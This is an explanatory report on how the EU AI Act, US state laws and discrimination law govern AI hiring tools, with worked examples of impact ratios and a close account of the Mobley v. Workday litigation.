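Unlike codes of ethics and voluntary standards, a binding law can make an employer keep records, hand them to an authority and pay a penalty, and it can let a rejected applicant sue. But the EU's main duties for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, and US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing one of the two main kinds of discrimination claim. There is also little evidence yet that AI laws have made decisions fairer.

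### Forbidding an outcome or requiring a process

Discrimination law forbids certain treatment and certain unjustified effects, and mostly leaves employers to decide how to avoid them. Other laws require a process, such as managing risks, documenting a model or assessing its impact.

Suppose one vendor has a complete file of risk assessments and test results, but its tool rejects 100 capable people from group B because managers underrated people like them. Even if the vendor followed every required step, an applicant could still have a discrimination claim. A second vendor with a fair tool but no records breaks the process law, even though it hasn't harmed anyone.

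Penalising the second vendor serves a purpose, because without records nobody can tell that its tool is fair. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. Discrimination law gives her a claim, and a process law can require vendors to produce the evidence she needs to prove it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act mainly sets procedural requirements. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and divides the duties between the vendor (the "provider") and the employer (the "deployer").

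| Subject | The vendor must | The employer must |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct bias | Check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Transparency | Make the output clear enough for the employer to interpret | Tell applicants and affected workers about the tool, and explain decisions on request |
| Human oversight | Build the tool so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
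| Monitoring | Track the tool's performance after sale | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report risks and suspend a risky tool |

The Act also requires the data to be as free of errors as possible, according to the text quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). Managers' ratings can be representative and still wrong, so a vendor that checks the mix of people in its data also needs to check the ratings for errors.

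The vendor owes its transparency duty to the employer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Applicants have a separate right to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Deployer obligations* by RTR, the Austrian regulator. This right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve the tool's list.

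The Act's oversight rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require the vendor to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, given how readily people followed a biased AI in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. An employer could test this by adding some wrongly rejected CVs to the pile and counting how many of them its reviewers accept.

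The strongest duty on employers is to suspend use of a risky tool. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer with reason to think that a tool may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights to stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. New York's Local Law 144 has no such duty. But the EU Act doesn't specify an impact ratio at which the duty begins, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 could argue that the tool reflects different base rates and keep using it.

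Most private employers also do not have to assess a tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. That duty applies to public authorities and to users of credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

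### When the duties begin

EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most emotion recognition at work |
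| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias testing |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, and enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring, credit and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

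An employer using a screening tool in December 2026 therefore has none of the duties in the earlier table. The Act's right to an explanation isn't postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

If a vendor lawfully puts a tool on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to that tool until its design changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. A vendor could therefore rush a product to market in November 2027 and then put off major improvements, because they would make it subject to all the high-risk rules.

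### State laws on hiring in the United States

The United States has no federal law written for AI in hiring. Several states have their own rules, some of which target outcomes and others process.

| Rules | Main requirements for employers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Don't use AI that has a discriminatory effect; don't use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups; give notice | In force since January 2026 |
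| California civil rights rules | Don't use automated systems that discriminate; keep the related records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Give notice, provide information on request and, in some cases, allow people to opt out | Employers must comply from January 2027 |
| Colorado | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct data and ask for human review | Due to begin in January 2027 |

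Illinois deals directly with postcodes that stand in for race, which an explanation tool can't identify by itself.

California's civil rights rules combine the two kinds of law by forbidding discrimination and making an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence when someone sues. An employer that tested recently, found a gap and fixed it is in a better position than one that never tested. The state's privacy rules have a weakness similar to New York's, because they cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

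Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with risk management and impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May with the narrower law in the table. Under the new law, applicants should still learn that software played a part in a rejection, but employers will not have to look for bias in advance.

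### When a technical fix is itself discrimination

American law recognises both disparate impact and disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Using bias-mitigation software to reduce the risk of a disparate-impact claim can create grounds for a disparate-treatment claim.

A law can forbid a technical method of reducing bias. For example, Fairlearn's threshold optimiser can set a different pass mark for each group. Since 1991, the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated a hiring tool's score as the result of such a test, separate pass marks for these groups would be unlawful even if they improved the impact ratio.

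Employers can also break the law by throwing out test results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

The law is less clear about changes made during development. Reweighing uses each person's group in training, but the finished model can apply the same pass mark to everyone without using an applicant's group. An employer faces less legal risk if it drops a requirement that doesn't predict performance, replaces managers' ratings with work samples, or advertises more widely. These changes also tend to address the cause of the gap, so in this respect the law encourages better remedies.

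EU law sets similar limits. It allows some positive action, such as preferring a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, but rejects automatic and unconditional preference. Separate pass marks for men and women would be hard to defend.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The order couldn't repeal the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves. But they can no longer rely on the EEOC to investigate at public expense, which matters most when the evidence is on a vendor's servers.

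### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An employer can't test for racial bias without information on race, which EU data protection law treats as a special category and normally forbids organisations to process. The same rule covers health and religion but not sex or age, so testing for sex or age bias faces fewer obstacles.

The original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited exception, and the Omnibus extended it to employers and to other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The organisation must restrict access, document its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for limits of this kind in a joint opinion, which the National Law Review summarised.

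The condition that bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data could be awkward in practice. If the employer knows applicants' ethnicity and the vendor runs the model, the employer might be unable to send its records to the vendor for testing. It could instead match the tool's results to its own records and send the vendor only totals, for example that 500 of 1,000 applicants passed in one group and 300 of 1,000 in the other.

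The exception also doesn't oblige employers to test, so one that would rather not know can still decline to collect the data.

### Why European law resists a single metric

Under EU discrimination law, a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that software can't apply this test with a fixed formula. European courts haven't settled on one threshold, one kind of statistic or one way of choosing whom to compare, and judges adapt all three to the case.

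The choice of which people to compare can alone decide the result. The perfect screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 among all applicants but 1.0 among qualified ones, because every qualified person passes. A court would have to decide which group to use, and that might depend on whether the employer's definition of "qualified" was fair.

Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength but accept that developers and judges need some common evidence. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, then repeats the comparison within relevant categories, such as the job people applied for.

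Suppose an employer has warehouse jobs, where half of applicants pass, and office jobs, where a tenth do. In group A, 800 people apply for the warehouse and 200 for the office. In group B, the numbers are reversed.

| | Passed in A | Passed in B | B's share of accepted | B's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Office | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 80% | 80% |
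| Both | 420 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 30% | 59% |

Overall, group B looks badly treated, but the disparity disappears within each job. This may mean the tool is not at fault. But if the employer had shown its warehouse advertisements mainly to group A, separating the jobs would hide the problem. A judge can use the measure in her reasoning, but she still has to make the judgment herself.

Because of this flexibility, a vendor can't know in advance that its tool is lawful, and an applicant can't know that she would win a case. A fixed threshold would be more predictable, but New York's experience suggests that employers would learn to meet it without making hiring fairer.

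### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on AI hiring is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley alleges that the company's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are African American, over 40 or disabled (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it.

Workday wasn't the employer, so Mobley argued that it could be liable as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). If the agent argument succeeds, employers and vendors will find it harder to blame each other for a tool's effects.

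In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar. Workday objected that the group could include millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reports.

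Workday lost two more rulings in 2026. In June, Judge Lin let the claims under California law proceed, partly because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants can't bring such claims, so Workday could still defeat the federal age claim on this point.

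On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which contain details that outsiders rarely see. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one. If that is right, many people who blame Workday's AI for a rejection may never have been scored by it.

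Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. This is a weak argument, because most applications fail everywhere. Suppose the features halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 8% to 4%. If she applied for 25 jobs at each kind of employer, she could expect 23 failures without the features and 24 with them. She could hardly notice the difference, even though the impact ratio would be 0.5.

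Only selection rates by age could settle the matter, but Workday says the data from discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, contain no ages. The plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyse age. Discovery has also been slow. According to a court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the plaintiffs complained in January 2026 that late or incomplete documents had forced them to postpone "virtually all depositions".

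More than three years after the case began, the court has established who can sue whom but not whether the tools disadvantage older people. A discrimination law can give applicants a powerful claim without giving them the data to prove it. If a process law had required the vendor or its customers to record applicants' ages and selection rates from the start, either side might have been able to settle the main factual question quickly.

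### Do laws change what companies do?

Some evidence suggests that regulation motivates companies to act. In the start-up survey by Bessen and colleagues, firms affected by privacy regulation were more likely to have ethical principles for AI. Firms with experience of the GDPR were also more likely to have taken costly steps because of their principles, such as dropping training data.

This is a correlation among the 6% of start-ups that replied. The GDPR may have led firms to take ethics seriously, or firms that sell to cautious European customers may have needed to address both. A founder might also describe dropping personal data as a matter of principle when the firm did it only to comply with the law.

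People who work on AI ethics often want regulation, because a legal deadline helps them ask for staff and money. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use this effect, since companies start to build expertise when they expect a law. Many of the nine practitioners interviewed for Malone-Gawu's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) saw policy intervention as a safeguard, and they said that without a mandate, each organisation interprets ethics for itself. These interviews can show why some practitioners want a law, but not whether it would work.

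Delaying a law can have the opposite effect. An ethics manager who won a budget in 2025 by citing the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026 has since seen it postponed by 16 months, and her colleagues may not believe the next deadline.

Companies can also comply only on paper. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. New York's audit rules show why, since an employer could satisfy them with scores from a random-number function. The same could happen under the AI Act if a vendor wrote a long risk assessment that nobody uses and an authority approved it after checking only that the document exists.

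The Omnibus does let public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents created under the Act. They go through the market surveillance authority, which must request the documents from the vendor or employer if necessary. An equality body investigating a screening tool could ask for its bias tests, whereas Mobley's lawyers have had to fight for documents. This will help only if those bodies have staff who can understand the tests. New York's enforcement agency could also check bias audits, but it missed most of the possible violations in them.

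Process laws also burden small firms more in proportion to their size. If the paperwork for a high-risk tool takes one person a year, that is a tenth of the workforce at a ten-person start-up and a thousandth at a company of 1,000. Almost half the firms in the survey by Bessen and colleagues had fewer than 11 employees. The researchers also cite earlier studies suggesting that privacy regulation can hold back smaller firms by limiting the data they need to grow.

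EU lawmakers have responded with simpler documentation for smaller firms and quality-management duties scaled to a firm's size. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the high-risk duties are still excessive. The complaint about cost is fair, but according to the Omnibus, much of the unexpected burden comes from missing standards and authorities. A small vendor that must guess what "sufficiently representative" means will probably spend more on lawyers than one with a clear test to run.
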